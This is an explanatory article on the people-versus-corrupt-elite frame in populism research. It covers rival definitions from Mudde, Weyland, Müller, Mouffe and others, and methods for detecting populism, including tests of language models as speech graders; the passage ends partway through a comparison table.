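# The people-versus-corrupt-elite frame in populist discourse

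## What is the people-versus-corrupt-elite frame?

The people-versus-corrupt-elite frame presents politics as a moral struggle between a good, united people and a corrupt, self-serving elite. Political scientists mostly treat it as the core of populism. Journalists and scholars apply that word to movements with little else in common, such as the American People's Party of the late nineteenth century, Juan Perón's movement in Argentina, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela, and the radical-right parties of Jörg Haider in Austria and Jean-Marie Le Pen in France. Politicians seldom call themselves populists, and others usually use the label as a reproach. In *Populism* (2017), the political scientists Cas Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser note that even Perón and the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, two of the least disputed cases, did not call themselves populists.

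In everyday speech, "populism" often means either appealing to gut feeling with simple answers to hard problems, or giveaways such as a tax cut just before an election. Mudde set both meanings aside in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), the article behind most current research. He pointed out that every campaign uses slogans and that nobody has a neutral way to tell honest policies from opportunistic ones. He thought "demagogy" and "opportunism" were better names for these things. Most scholarly definitions already referred to both "the people" and "the elite", and he based his own on the relationship between them.

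### The definition and its parts

Mudde defines populism as an ideology whose adherents divide society into "two homogeneous and antagonistic groups", the pure people and the corrupt elite, and argue that politics "should be an expression of the volonté générale (general will) of the people". Researchers call this an ideational definition because, on this view, populism is a set of ideas, regardless of who voices them or why.

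A populist speaker treats the people as homogeneous, with one outlook and one set of interests, and treats rival party leaders, bankers and editors as a single elite. Mudde borrows the political scientist Paul Taggart's term "the heartland" for the place where this virtuous and unified people lives in the populist imagination. Its inhabitants are a mythical subset of the real population, and speakers in the same country define them differently. British Conservatives used to speak of "Middle England", while the British National Party spoke of "the native British people".

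The distinction between the people and the elite is moral. A speaker may use money or office to identify the elite, but condemns it for being corrupt. Opponents are then seen as evil rather than as people with other priorities, and compromise with them as a kind of contamination. Because the distinction is moral, a president can stay on the people's side indefinitely. Many scholars had argued that populists could not last in power, since winning office would make them the elite. Chávez and the Slovak prime minister Vladimír Mečiar avoided this, Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser write, by claiming that real power lay with shadowy forces behind the elected government. The moral distinction also allows convenient exceptions. Haider's Freedom Party regularly attacked "the media" for defending the elite but spared the *Kronen Zeitung*, a tabloid that supported it and that almost one in five Austrians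 read.

A populist's accusation against the elite can be true. Chávez blamed Venezuela's economic elite for frustrating his plans, and the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras blamed lobbyists and oligarchs. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser remark in passing that both accusations had some basis. Whether a speaker counts as populist depends on how the speaker constructs the claim, not on whether the elite is actually corrupt.

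The general will comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who separated it from the "will of all". The will of all is the sum of private wishes at a given moment, while the general will is what people want when they join as a community and legislate for their common interest. Populists keep the idea but replace public deliberation with common sense. They believe that the people already know what is good for them, and that a politician's job is to see it and carry it out. Chávez said in his 2007 inaugural address, "All individuals are subject to error and seduction, but not the people". Populists therefore like referendums and are impatient with courts and other unelected bodies that stand in the way. They can still welcome experts. The Social Credit movement in Canada, which Mudde counts among the most successful populist movements, wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to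 work out the means without altering the people's wishes.

If the people have a single, obvious will, no one has an honest reason to dissent from it. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser see this idea as the main way populism can lead to authoritarian rule, although they also credit populists with bringing into politics groups that the established parties had ignored.

### Two opposites, and a thin centre

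Critics of the ideational definition complained that it was loose enough to fit every politician. Mudde responded by naming two things it excludes.

Elitism divides society into the same two moral camps as populism but swaps their roles. Elitists see the people as dangerous, dishonest and vulgar and the elite as morally and intellectually superior, and they think politics should be left mainly or wholly to the elite. Among elitists, Francisco Franco and Augusto Pinochet rejected democracy on these grounds, while the economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted a limited form of it. In *Backlash among the dominant*, Spruyt, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark and Greece and found elitist views more common in socially dominant groups. They suspected a backlash against populist success, which is plausible, but their finding does not show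 why people hold these views.

Pluralism is the view that society consists of many overlapping groups with legitimate, conflicting interests. Populists and elitists both divide society into a good side and a bad side, though they disagree about which is which. Pluralists reject that division. They think power should be widely distributed and see compromise as a normal part of politics. Mudde thought in 2004 that most mainstream parties still had pluralist programmes, even though their leaders used populist language. For example, William Hague, the Conservative leader in the British election of 2001, called the New Labour leadership "the condescending liberal elite", while Labour presented itself as the champion of the true English people against upper-class privilege.

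Politicians with very different ideologies can use the frame because it contains so little. Socialists and liberals have views on property, welfare and the reach of the state, but the belief that the people are good and the elite corrupt doesn't imply any particular tax rate. Mudde therefore calls populism a thin-centred ideology, meaning a small set of ideas that includes little about policy and usually needs to be combined with a fuller ideology. Latin American populists were mostly neoliberals in the 1990s, like Alberto Fujimori in Peru, and mostly radical leftists in the 2000s, like Chávez.

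### Who gets to be the people

The host ideology also strongly influences who belongs to the people. Speakers can use "the people" to mean the sovereign citizenry, the common folk whose tastes and manners the dominant culture looks down on, or the nation, and they usually mix these meanings.

Until recently, evidence on whom parties count as the people and the elite came mainly from case studies. *The anatomy of populist ideology* (Meijers, Huber and Zaslove, 2026) provides scores for 312 parties in 31 European countries. The scores come from a survey of country specialists, 850 of whom were contacted in spring 2023 and 324 of whom completed it. On a scale from zero (complete exclusion) to ten (complete inclusion), the specialists rated how far each party regards citizens with a migration background and very wealthy citizens as part of the people, and politicians, journalists, corporate executives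 and academics as part of the elite. They also scored each party's populism, economic position and nativism, meaning how far it saw non-native people and ideas as a threat to the nation.

Radical-right parties shut out citizens with a migration background and were fairly indifferent to wealth. Radical-left parties did the reverse. But populism accounts for little of the exclusion of migrants. In a statistical model that included populism, nativism and economic position, one more point of nativism was associated with a score 0.80 lower on the inclusion of migrants. One more point of populism was associated with a score 0.06 lower, which is barely distinguishable from chance. This fits Mudde's complaint, in a 2024 interview with the populism research blog POP, that reporters and academics use "populist" as a polite word for the far right. He said nativism is the core of far-right ideology and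 populism the least important part of it. Populism did seem to strengthen existing exclusion. Left-wing populist parties were less welcoming to migrants than other left-wing parties, and right-wing populist parties were less welcoming to the rich than other right-wing parties.

By contrast, a party's populism predicted whom it placed in the elite better than its ideology did. The more populist the party, the more likely it was to include all four groups, especially journalists. Ideology still mattered, since left-wing populists were the most likely to name executives, and populism affected how parties viewed academics only on the right.

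These are specialists' judgements about parties' reputations. In the findings on the people, the model accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in how parties treat migrants, but that figure may be inflated because the same specialists answered the questions about nativism and migrants, which are nearly the same question. The models of the elite account for between 43 and 59 per cent, which is harder to attribute to the wording of the questions.

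### One closed hospital

Suppose a government closes the hospital in a small town, and three residents explain why.

Three people object to the closure of an emergency ward. The first thinks the ministry made a mistake by relying on two years of unusually low admissions, and wants the ward reopened because ambulances now take forty minutes. The second thinks the minister committed a crime by taking money from a developer who wanted the site, and wants him to resign and stand trial. The third thinks the closure was a betrayal and says, "They have never cared about people like us. The parties, the consultants and the papers are all in it together. Everybody here knows what the people want, and it's time the people decided."

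Only the resident who talks of betrayal is using the populist frame, because that resident accuses a whole class of moral wrongdoing and sets against it a people with a single will. The resident who accuses the minister alleges far more corruption, with a payment and a motive, but accuses only one man. A pluralist could make that accusation, and so could a member of the minister's own party. The frame needs both a corrupt elite and a united people. "They're all in it together" alone is anti-elitism, the charge that those in power are corrupt as a group, and a person who says it might want a judge or a general to take over. "The people of this town deserve a hospital" is people-centrism, praise of ordinary people as good and entitled to rule, in a form so mild that almost any candidate would say it.

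The appeal to what "the people want" also makes reopening the ward a matter of obedience, with no competing interests to weigh. A pluralist would ask about patients in the next town, who may have gained a better-equipped hospital from the merger. The betrayal story has no place for those patients, except as people who have also sold out. A left-wing populist could tell that story with private health companies as "they", and a right-wing one could add that the money went to migrants. Both versions are populist because they set the people against a corrupt elite.

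### From one minister to all of them

Adding "and they're all like that" turns an accusation of crime against one politician into an accusation that the whole elite has betrayed the people. The political scientist David Easton worried about that step. He distinguished specific support, which is people's satisfaction with particular leaders, policies and results, from diffuse support, which is their attachment to the system's institutions and principles. In his theory, diffuse support is a reservoir of goodwill that carries a system through bad governments. In a note to *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), written soon after Watergate, he asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, and warned that "the verbal shift may be small but the attitudinal leap can be traumatic".

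Diffuse distrust is the loss of this second kind of support. A mistaken closure or a bribed minister reduces specific support for the government, and voters can restore it by electing somebody else. If voters believe every established party is part of the betrayal, electing another of those parties does not restore their support. Diffuse distrust differs from populism, because someone who distrusts every institution but does not believe in a virtuous people is a cynic. Populists also do not usually want to abolish the system. Mudde calls them reformist because they oppose the established parties and claim to offer a new kind of party.

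Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, tested Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support on 29 waves of a German panel that put the same questions to the same people between October 2016 and October 2024. They followed eight measures, from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. As Easton would have expected, the specific measures fluctuated more than the diffuse ones. But the answers fell along a single scale instead of two, which favours the political scientist Pippa Norris's later view that support is a continuum. Discontent also did not reliably start with the specific measures and spread to the diffuse ones, since a change in almost any measure tended to predict later changes in the others. The evidence that diffuse support acts as a protective reservoir was weak. The study covers one country with fairly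 high support for its system, but it suggests that anger at one minister and distrust of institutions are less separate than Easton's theory holds, and that a person can move from either one to the other.

### Why this definition won

Mudde's definition is more widely used than its rivals, which treat populism as a style of performance or as a leader's strategy for gaining power. By Mudde's count on Google Scholar, his article drew 544 citations between 2004 and 2014 and 1,153 in 2023 alone. Much of that growth came from events, since citations took off after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, and he told POP that many who cite the article have probably not read it. He attributed its earlier, slower success to the fact that nearly everyone already associated populism with the people and the elite, and he gave them one clear sentence in an essay that both qualitative and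 quantitative researchers could use. His definition also applies to the public, because it treats populism as a set of ideas, which voters can hold, whereas a strategy or a style belongs to the politician.

The frame is also easy to turn into a questionnaire, which makes Mudde uneasy. The survey by Meijers and colleagues scores parties separately on anti-elitism, people-centrism, the indivisibility of the people, the general will and a good-against-evil outlook, then averages the scores. A party that hates the elite but has no interest in the people would therefore score as moderately populist, though by Mudde's 2004 definition it isn't populist at all. Mudde told POP that it makes sense to ask how populist a party is only after establishing that it is populist. Among European parties the dispute is mostly theoretical for now, because the five scores are so closely correlated that few parties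 can be high on one and low on the rest.

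## Is populism a set of beliefs, a style or a way of gaining power?

Hugo Chávez counts as a populist under every definition that political scientists commonly use. This is because he portrayed politics as a struggle between a virtuous Venezuelan people and a corrupt oligarchy, talked to his followers on live television for hours at a time, and governed with no established party between himself and them. Politicians and movements that did only some of these things count as populist under some definitions but not others. This matters because researchers have to choose their cases before they can study what causes populism or what it does to a country.

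*Again, What Is Populism?* (Review of Democracy, 2024) reports that many authors adopt Mudde's definition to avoid this dispute. Others still define populism as a strategy or a style, and some who accept Mudde's frame deny that populism is an ideology.

### A leader and a mass following

The best-known rival definition comes from Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who studies Latin American populists. In 2001 he defined populism as a strategy by which a personalistic leader seeks or exercises government power through direct support from large numbers of mostly unorganised followers. In *The Populist Threat to Democracy* (2024), Weyland separates two elements of this strategy. Personalism means that the leader dominates the movement, picks its candidates and overrides its rules. Plebiscitarianism means that the leader draws power from direct appeals to a mass public through rallies, television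 or social media, rather than from party branches or patronage.

A ruler needs both elements to qualify as a populist. Nicolás Maduro succeeded Chávez and kept his rhetoric, but Weyland excludes him because he lacks charisma. Weyland also excludes Daniel Ortega, because he relied on a disciplined party and its patronage machine to win back Nicaragua's presidency in 2006.

Weyland argues that the leader is central to populism because "the people" of a modern country need somebody to speak for them. They are millions of individuals with conflicting interests, who cannot act together or even agree on what they want. A politician who promises to carry out the people's will is in practice asking them to hand over their power to whoever claims to know that will. Chávez used to announce that he was the people and the people were Chávez, and Evo Morales of Bolivia took the Twitter handle @EvoEsPueblo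 ("Evo is the people"). On this argument, researchers who define populism by the promise to empower the people mistake what populists promise for what they do.

He also complains that the ideational definition classifies cases badly. The most rigorous scoring of speeches, by the political scientist Kirk Hawkins, misses leaders whom almost all regional experts call populist, including Carlos Menem and the Kirchners in Argentina and Álvaro Uribe in Colombia. This objection is weaker than it looks, because specialists on Latin America formed their list of populists in a region where populism usually arrived with a dominant president. A definition built around dominant presidents was therefore likely to match their list.

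Rueda (2021), in *Is Populism a Political Strategy?*, makes three objections to the strategic approach: it treats leaders as rational maximisers of support, it neglects everybody except the leader, and it condemns populists in advance. The last objection has some basis, since Weyland writes of "nefarious designs" and "toxic masculinity", but his definition doesn't depend on that language. The neglect of followers is harder to fix. Weyland describes leaders as opportunists with weak convictions and their followers as fervent believers in a redemptive mission. If populism depends on the followers' belief, researchers should study what they believe.

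Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser (2017) argue in *The Ideational Approach to Populism* that people who voted for Perón in the 1940s, or for Arturo Alessandri in Chile in the 1920s, were glad that a politician had finally taken up their own ideas about how politics should work, and were not simply drawn in by the candidate's charisma.

### Manners and performance

Other scholars look at how populists behave in public. Pierre Ostiguy places politicians on an axis from "high" to "low" that cuts across left and right. High politicians are polished and talk in procedural terms. Low ones use slang, curse, show their appetites and prefer strong leaders to committees. Ostiguy defines populism as the defiant flaunting of the low. Benjamin Moffitt, in *The Global Rise of Populism* (2016), calls it a political style with three features: an appeal to the people against the elite, bad manners, and the performance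 of crisis or threat.

Weyland concedes that this describes populists quite accurately, but thinks it covers only their appearance. He asks how the billionaire Donald Trump can claim to be the authentic voice of his core followers, and takes the absurdity of that claim as proof that populist talk is insincere. Ostiguy's axis suggests a better answer, which is that voters may judge Trump by his "low" speech and tastes rather than his "high" wealth.

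Weyland is more persuasive than Moffitt on crises. Moffitt emphasises how leaders stage a crisis, but Weyland replies that real conditions set narrow limits on when the staging works. Alberto Fujimori won overwhelming support in Peru because hyperinflation and a guerrilla war were real problems that he could end. Weyland's argument is about when the style succeeds, though, and a populist whom nobody believes could still have the style.

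Polite populists are a bigger difficulty for the stylistic view. Pim Fortuyn, one of the least disputed cases in Europe, was a former professor who wore tailored suits and kept a butler. Defenders of the definition can say that his bad manners lay in what he was willing to say about immigration and Islam. But then "bad manners" means breaking whatever rules the established parties keep, which is close to anti-elitism again.

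### A frame without an ideology

Paris Aslanidis, a political scientist at Yale, accepts nearly all of Mudde's definition of populism but rejects the word "ideology". *Is populism an ideology?* (Aslanidis 2016) argues that the word is a conceptual and methodological mistake. In an interview with the Illiberalism Studies Program, he explained the conceptual objection. He said that an ideology points to fairly coherent policies, and that he cannot believe Chávez and Silvio Berlusconi, or Bernie Sanders and Trump, share an ideology.

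Mudde argues that populism is a thin-centred ideology, which borrows its policies from elsewhere. Aslanidis thinks this definition is too broad. If a few core ideas with political implications are enough, then vegans, Eurosceptics, anti-vaccination campaigners and feminists all have thin-centred ideologies too. He adds that Michael Freeden, the theorist who coined the term, has denied that populism is a thin-centred ideology.

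Aslanidis prefers to call populism a collective action frame, a term from the study of social movements. Such a frame is a way of talking that defines a grievance and assigns blame for it, which gives people a reason to act together. A populist frame presents assorted grievances as one battle between the people and the elite. Speakers can use it to varying degrees, and he objects that calling populism an ideology hides these differences.

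Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser call the choice between "discourse" and "ideology" minor and use the words more or less interchangeably. They are right when the task is scoring speeches, but the choice matters more when the question is what a speaker believes. A cynic who recites an ideology is only pretending to hold it, but a cynic can use a frame as well as anyone.

*The dangerous myth of populism as a thin ideology* challenges Mudde by asking whether populism is a full ideology instead. It argues that a full ideology needs a comprehensive programme of political change and staying power, and after examining the record of the United States, Sweden and India, it leaves open whether populism has both. Staying power looks easier to grant now than when Mudde wrote in 2004, but the programme is harder to find because much of what populists in those three countries want comes from nationalism.

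### Three awkward cases

Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002 with a mass following and hardly any populist rhetoric. Occupy Wall Street, the protest that began in New York in September 2011, had a slogan about the people and the elite but no leader. William Hague led Britain's Conservatives, one of the most established parties in the world, and borrowed the people-versus-elite frame for the 2001 election. The definitions classify these cases as follows.

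| Populism as | Uribe, 2002 | Occupy, 2011 | Hague, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of ideas | No | Probably | His language only |
| A leader's strategy | Yes, though disputed | No | No |
| A style | No | Partly | He tried |
| A frame | Barely | Yes | Yes, to a degree |

Uribe resembled a populist in his strategy, but less so in his stated beliefs. He failed to secure the Liberal Party's nomination, ran as a dissident, and won 53 per cent of the vote in a field of eleven. After a hundred days, 74 per cent of Colombians polled by Gallup viewed him favourably. He governed under emergency powers, promoted a referendum against corruption, and travelled the country holding public meetings. But in his manifesto he dreamed of a tolerant middle class and said he feared "both demagogy and populism". His harshest words were for left-wing guerrillas, whom he did not describe as an elite.

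Dugas (2003), in *The emergence of Neopopulism in Colombia?*, rejects the case for calling Uribe a neopopulist. Uribe was bookish and had little charisma. By election day he had the backing of 55 of 102 senators, whose regional networks brought out voters for him. In office he respected the Constitutional Court's rulings against his emergency powers and negotiated the referendum with Congress. His support also rose with income, from 59 per cent in the poorest group of a post-election survey to 100 per cent in the richest. But Dugas, unlike Weyland, included anti-elitist speech and lower-class support in his definition, which partly determined his conclusion. He was also writing only six months into the presidency. Uribe later had the constitution amended so that he could run again, won in 2006, and accepted the court's decision in 2010 to bar him from a third term. His presidency was therefore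 more personal than Dugas saw, but still less domineering than Weyland's description requires.

Occupy divided the country into the 99 per cent and the 1 per cent. Aslanidis classes the wave of square protests that followed the financial crisis, which included Occupy, as populist because the protesters built a popular identity against the power of an elite. According to Barrios Suvelza's *Is populism a kind of ideology*, the theorist Nadia Urbinati accepts that Occupy used populist discourse but denies that this made it populism. On Mudde's definition, it is doubtful whether Occupy appealed to a general will, because its assemblies spent long evenings seeking consensus instead of assuming that the people already knew what they wanted.

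Weyland argues that populism cannot exist without a leader, so he expects leaderless movements to acquire one. He cites Podemos, the Spanish party that grew out of the 2011 protests. It promised bottom-up decision-making, but its top leader soon dominated the party and purged his main rival.

Weyland's definition clearly excludes Hague, since a Conservative leader answers to members of parliament, a party and a century and a half of custom. Hague fits Ostiguy's definition only as a failed attempt, because the press laughed at him when he told *GQ* magazine in 2000 that he used to drink fourteen pints of beer a day as a teenager. For Mudde, only his language was populist. The Loop's *Populism is not just something that populists 'are'* allows for such cases because it applies the word to what politicians communicate as well as to what they are. Aslanidis allows for them most naturally by treating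 populism as a matter of degree, so that Hague can be somewhat populist in May and less so in July.

Stronger cases of populism are also hard to classify because a leader's rhetoric can change over time. Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser had readers score the speeches of Argentine, Chilean and Peruvian presidents across the twentieth century from zero to two for populism. Perón's speeches after his return to the presidency, in 1973 and 1974, averaged zero. Menem campaigned in 1989 against financiers and a governing party that he said had betrayed the people, then told Congress at his inauguration that all Argentines shared the blame for the country's failure. Fujimori's populist rhetoric disappeared after his first term.

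Under the ideational definition, a politician can stop being a populist by changing his speeches, while he would still be one under the strategic definition. Some of those low scores may come from the sample, which the researchers say leaned towards ribbon-cuttings and foreign visits, where presidents seldom denounce anyone. But Menem's inaugural address, given at neither kind of event, was conciliatory.

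### Who may speak for the people

Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, would reject all three of these cases. In *What Is Populism?* (2016) he argues that criticising elites is necessary for populism but not sufficient, since every opposition does it, and that populists also claim that they alone represent the people. Barrios Suvelza quotes his phrase for this, a "particular moralistic imagination of politics".

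Müller argues that populism is anti-pluralist because populists claim that they alone represent the people. If that were true, their rivals would be illegitimate, and citizens who voted for those rivals could not belong to the real people. An election that the populists lost could not reflect what the real people want, so something must have gone wrong with it. When Viktor Orbán lost the Hungarian election of 2002, he said that the nation could not be in opposition. Occupy's slogan, "We are the 99 per cent", is not populist by Müller's definition, because his populists imply that they are the hundred per cent. He says the American People's Party was not populist either, although it gave populism its name.

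Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, defends setting the people against the elite in *For a Left Populism* (2018). She argues that by the end of the twentieth century the big parties of left and right had converged on the same market policies, so electing a new government changed little. In her account, no one represented the people who lost out until the radical right offered to. She wants the left to define the conflict differently, as one between the people and an oligarchy, and to unite workers, migrants, feminists and environmentalists against that oligarchy.

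Mouffe denies that this threatens pluralism. In her account, the people do not already exist with a single will. Politics has to assemble them from different demands, an idea she shares with her late collaborator Ernesto Laclau. She also distinguishes enemies, whom we try to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas we fight while accepting their right to defend them. She thinks democracy needs adversaries, and that a politics that hides conflict leaves the far right to mobilize people's anger.

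Part of this disagreement is over the definition of populism. Mouffe would call a movement populist if it attacked the oligarchy and accepted defeat in an election, while Müller would not. They could both be right about that movement. The substantive disagreement is whether dividing society into people and elite tends to lead a movement or leader to claim that they alone represent the people.

To win that argument, Müller would have to show that movements which start by setting the people against a corrupt elite usually go on to claim that they alone represent the people, and that movements making this claim treat courts, rivals and lost elections worse than comparable parties do. Otherwise his populists are anti-pluralist only by definition. Weyland's book offers some evidence. Seven of the forty populist governments it examines destroyed democracy: those of Fujimori, Chávez, Morales, Orbán,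 Rafael Correa in Ecuador, Nayib Bukele in El Salvador and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. Weyland attributes democracy's survival under the others mainly to strong institutions and the lack of a crisis or an oil windfall to exploit, so Müller can say that many of them would have destroyed it too if they could.

Weyland's count covers only populist governments, so it cannot show that they are worse than others. He also chose governments whose leaders were dominant, and that dominance is a plausible cause of the damage. When he made the count, before Trump returned to office in 2025, he still judged American democracy very safe.

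To show that populism can renew democracy, Mouffe would need an example of a movement that set the people against an elite, won power, widened participation and left its opponents free to defeat it. If Weyland is right, Podemos did little to widen participation. Syriza governed Greece from 2015, lost the 2019 election and handed over power. This counts against the view that populists never accept defeat, but it does not show that Syriza renewed democracy.

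Argentina's Radical Party may be her best case. It refused to take part in elections until the reforms of 1912, denounced the regime as "a pile of decaying rubbish" and claimed to act for the people. Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser find some populism in the speeches of its leader, Hipólito Yrigoyen, and credit the party with opening democracy to the middle class. Yrigoyen won the presidency in 1916 and left office when his term ended in 1922. The evidence is thin, since Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser had only one speech a year for most of that term, and Yrigoyen's elected successor came from his own party.

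### Does populism need a leader?

In *Populism in Venezuela*, an early study of Chávez's movement, Hawkins included a charismatic bond between voters and politicians in the definition of populism, along with talk of the people and the elite. By 2017, Hawkins and Rovira Kaltwasser had moved the bond from the definition to the explanation. They reason that populist talk invites every citizen to become an activist, and that a crowd of activists is hard to coordinate through a professional hierarchy, whereas a charismatic leader can direct them and still seem to be one of them. They think populist movements need charisma to win elections but can be populist without it.

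Weyland cites a study by Böhmelt, Ezrow and Lehrer (2022), which found that populist parties are overwhelmingly leader-centred, as support for his definition. The finding seems to support definitions that don't require a dominant leader at least as well. Researchers can discover that populist parties have dominant leaders only if they first identify those parties by something else. If a dominant leader is part of what "populist" means, the finding is true by definition. It is informative only if populism often comes with a dominant leader but doesn't require one.

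The choice also affects what researchers can investigate. If the definition of populism includes a leader, the frame is just one of the leader's tools. Leaving the leader out lets researchers test the frame by itself, attribute it to different speakers, and ask why so many movements that begin without a leader end up with one. Podemos is then a populist movement that came under a leader's control, whereas on Weyland's definition it was not populist until that happened.

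## How can populism be detected in a speech or a voter?

Researchers who treat populism as a set of ideas, or as a frame, can look for it in what politicians say and in what voters believe. Nearly every politician praises the people, and opposition parties routinely accuse others of corruption, so no single word or slogan is enough to identify the frame. Voters are hard to classify because most have never put their view of politics into words. A good method has to test for the whole frame, because praise for the people or accusations of corruption alone are not enough.

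### Grading a whole speech

In 2009, Kirk Hawkins adapted holistic grading, a method teachers use to mark essays, to political speeches, and populism researchers still treat his version as their benchmark. In holistic grading, teachers read the whole essay, compare it with sample essays whose marks they already know, and give it one mark, rather than adding up points for spelling and structure. *Populism Meets AI* (2025), by Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues, including Hawkins, sets out the procedure for speeches.

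Graders first learn the ideational definition of populism and a rubric that contrasts six populist features with six pluralist ones. A populist speaker sees politics as good against evil, gives ordinary issues cosmic importance, treats the people as a virtuous whole and the elite as a conspiracy, demands systemic change, and takes an "anything goes" attitude to the enemy.

They then study seven "anchor" speeches with known scores. Tony Blair's address to a meeting of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and George W. Bush's address to Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001 both score 0. A State of the Union address by Barack Obama scores 0.3, Stephen Harper's speech on a Canadian accountability law 1.0, Sarah Palin's to a Tea Party convention 1.5, Robert Mugabe's to a world summit on sustainable development 1.7, and one that Evo Morales gave after an uprising in Bolivia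 2.0. Bush drew a strong moral contrast between friends and enemies of freedom, but his speech scores 0 because the enemy was a terrorist network, not an elite accused of taking the government from the American people.

After training, a grader reads all of each speech in the original language and gives it a single score from 0 to 2. A 0 means little or no populism, a 1 means clear populism in a mild tone or only in places, and a 2 means strong populism throughout. Leaders talk differently on different occasions, so the team looks for four kinds of speech from each term in office: a campaign speech, a ribbon-cutting, a speech to an international audience and a famous speech.

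When two people grade the same speech, researchers measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. By convention, 0.8 is high enough for firm conclusions, and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative ones. Jenne, Hawkins and Castanho Silva (2021) reached 0.84 for populism in *Mapping Populism and Nationalism in Leader Rhetoric Across North America and Europe*.

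Hawkins, Aguilar and colleagues (2019) publish the scores as the *Global Populism Database*. Its second version covers 1,240 speeches by 241 presidents and prime ministers from 74 countries, most of them from between 2000 and 2022. These are the scores of three of those leaders:

| Speech | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | Milo Đukanović (Montenegro) | David Cameron (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
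| Campaign | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Famous | 1.93 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ribbon-cutting | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| International | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Erdoğan's average score is almost 1.5, but a researcher who read only his international speech would conclude that he was hardly a populist. Đukanović's speech scored 0.5 because one grader gave it 0 and the other gave it 1. Graders can also distinguish populism from related ideas such as nationalism. Jenne and colleagues name Cameron as a leader who used nationalist language without populism, and his scores here are close to zero.

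A study of the leaders of 30 European and two North American countries over twenty years found no general rise in populist speech, only increases in particular countries and sub-regions. But it covers only people who had won national office, so it would miss a rise among opposition parties, where most of Western Europe's populists have been.

Holistic grading is slow and expensive because graders need fluency in the language, knowledge of the country's politics and time to read long speeches. The single score doesn't show which passages led to it. Graders also usually know who is speaking, so Erdoğan's reputation, for example, may affect how they read an ambiguous line in one of his speeches.

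### Counting words

Researchers can list words that populists favour, such as "corrupt", "establishment" and "betray", and use a computer to count how often they occur. The count takes seconds, anyone can repeat it and get the same answer, and a researcher's opinion of a politician such as Erdoğan doesn't affect it. Drawing up a good list takes more work, and researchers have to do it again for each language, so these studies seldom cover more than a few countries.

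A word list detects only vocabulary. Suppose two residents object to the closure of their town's hospital. One says that the minister took a bribe, and would probably use the word "corrupt". The other says "They have never cared about people like us", which contains no word that belongs on a list. A word count would probably flag the first resident, although it is the second who sets the people against an elite.

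In *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse*, Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis (2025) split 70 of Donald Trump's speeches from June 2016 to January 2017 into about 15,000 sentences. Four Yale students labelled each sentence as anti-elitist, people-centric, both or neither, with an agreement alpha of 0.751 on a shared sample. Although nearly everyone calls Trump a populist, over 92 per cent of the sentences were neither, and only about 230, or 1.5 per cent, contained both halves of the frame.

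The researchers then had a simple program learn which words and short phrases went with each label. For anti-elitism it relied most on "donors", "establishment", "insiders", "rigged" and "special interests", and for people-centrism on phrases such as "the American people" and "forgotten". Its F1 score, which rises as a program finds more of the right sentences and flags fewer wrong ones, was 0.53 for anti-elitism and 0.39 for people-centrism, out of a maximum of 1. People-centrism is harder to detect because a speaker can mention the American people without claiming that they are virtuous or ought to rule.

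### Language models as graders

Jung and colleagues tested whether a large language model could replace a trained human grader. Their prompt of about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, gave the model the same training as a human grader, with the definition, the rubric, and the anchor speeches with an expert's reasoning for each score. They added three anchors to fill gaps in the middle of the scale: speeches by Tony Abbott of Australia (0.5), Ted Cruz (0.8) and Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico (1.3). The models had to reason step by step before scoring. Each model graded the twelve speeches in the table above five times, and the researchers compared the results with the human averages.

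The best models came close to the human graders' scores. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, was off by 0.15 points on average, and Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by 0.13. The weakest, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, was off by 0.41. It gave Erdoğan's campaign speech about 0.2, while the graders gave it 2. Even the better models tended not to use the top of the scale, and GPT-5 gave the same speech 1.7.

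The twelve speeches make an easy test, though, because nine are barely populist, scoring 0.5 or less, and the other three are strongly populist, scoring 1.73 or more. A model that could only tell these two groups apart would still correlate highly with the human graders (GPT-5's correlation was 0.97), even if it graded speakers in the middle, such as Harper or Cruz, badly. Those middle cases are harder to grade, and most arguments about who is a populist are about them.

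Two other worries are less serious. One is that the models may recognise Erdoğan and score him by reputation, but that couldn't explain why GPT-5 gave his international speech 0.18, against the humans' 0.2. The other is that the models may have been trained on the database's scores, which are public, and only tests on new speeches could rule that out. Team Populism, the research network behind the database, now offers its own prompt for coding populism, which should make such tests easier.

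Chalkidis and colleagues got much worse results from similar models, which they gave a short definition and one sentence at a time. Averaged over the three labels, GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0.50 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.57, while the simple keyword program, trained on the students' labels, scored 0.63. The best result, 0.75, came from RoBERTa, an older and far smaller language model also trained on those labels. Gemini did worse when allowed to reason before answering, because it then labelled more sentences as populist. When an expert relabelled the test speeches, RoBERTa's labels matched his more closely than the students' did (0.80 against 0.74).

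These results look contradictory until one sees what kind of mistake the models make. Chalkidis and colleagues also had students and one of the researchers label six speeches by five European politicians, and they compared the share of populist sentences with the share that Gemini found:

| Speaker | Share according to human coders | Share according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Weidel (Germany) | 1.2% | 9.9% |
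| Herbert Kickl (Austria) | 3.3% | 15.9% |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| Éric Zemmour (France) | 9.6% | 22.8% |
| Marine Le Pen (France) | 13.2% | 37.8% |
| Alexis Tsipras (Greece) | 26.8% | 48.3% |

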